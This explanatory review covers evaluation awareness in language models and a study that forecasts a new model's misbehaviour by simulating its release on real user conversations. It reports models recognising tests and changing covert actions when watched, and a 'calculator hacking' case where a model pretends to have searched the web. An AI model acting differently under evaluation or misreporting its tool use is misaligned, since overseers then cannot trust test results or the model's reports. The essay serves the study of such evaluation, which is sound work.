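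According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that an outside evaluator had declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

In other tests, models seldom mention that they might be being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies models that exploit loopholes in their instructions, found such remarks extremely rarely. But counting these remarks gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention testing less than 1% of the time, which doesn't prove that they are unaware of it.

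### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments with differing results. In one, adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning changed its rate of covert actions. In another, similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight reasoning models had little or no effect on their answers.

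Both results could be right. A model may mention a test and then do what it would have done anyway, especially if the task offers no reason to behave differently. Deleting the remark also might not stop the model from recognising the test, since the clues are still in the prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

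It also describes a way to reduce the effect. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An outside evaluator without access to a closed model's internals can't do this. The researchers also knew what behaviour to expect if the adjustment worked, because they had created the difference themselves. If an evaluator adjusts an ordinary model's activations and sees more misbehaviour, they have to work out whether the change revealed the model's normal conduct or damaged the model.

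### Forecasts from real conversations

Testing on real conversations is a simpler remedy, because they contain few signs of a test. OpenAI has long used production data in its evaluations, but it often chose prompts on which earlier models had failed. Those prompts show whether a new model fixes old failures, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues instead simulated the release of a new model with a random sample of ordinary conversations:

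1. Take conversations that users had with the previous model, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each one off after a randomly chosen message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
5. After release, count them again in real conversations with the new model and compare.

The fifth step, checking a forecast against what happened, is rare in safety testing. The study covers four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They analysed the three earlier releases in hindsight.

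Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of actual rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For disallowed content such as sexual material, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older tests with difficult prompts.

A much cheaper method did surprisingly well, however. It simply assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it.

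| Change in the actual rate | Kinds of misbehaviour | Simulation was closer |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5-fold | 9 | 3 |
| At least 1.5-fold | 11 | 8 |
| All | 20 | 11 |

Across all 20 kinds, the simulation was not significantly better than this assumption. It was more useful for the rates that changed, which matter most to a developer, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly. The method's best result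 also concerned calculator hacking, which an automated search of simulated conversations would have found before it first appeared in GPT-5.1. However, the search was done in hindsight, and finding one fairly common fault is little evidence that the method would find others.

The simulation was realistic enough that all three signs of awareness in GPT-5.2 appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The rates in the ordinary tests were much further off.

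### Privacy, tools and rare events

Privacy limits which conversations a developer can use. Williams and colleagues included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and traffic from other companies' software. They also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. If people choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, the forecasts could miss those questions.

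Privacy also keeps outsiders from repeating the study, so only OpenAI could check its own forecasts. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, counted the misbehaviour both before and after release. If it misses some kind of deception, both the forecast and the real count will omit it, and the two will still match.

Outsiders can use public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions are rough, but outsiders can make them with no help from the developer beyond access to the model. All the models in this comparison were OpenAI's, and WildChat consists of conversations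 with older OpenAI models, so the method may work less well for other companies' models.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because a new model with access to real tools might delete a file or send an email during the test. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' replies, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They then tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, the matching version of the code, a database of earlier replies and read-only access to network services. Few outside evaluators could assemble all of these resources.

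A simulation will probably miss very rare events. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate for this, but that requires knowing which conversations are risky. Heavier sampling also doesn't help with abilities that the previous model lacked. If only the new model can make payments, users had no reason to ask the old one for a payment, so even a very large sample of their conversations may not include a situation where the new model could send money to the wrong person.
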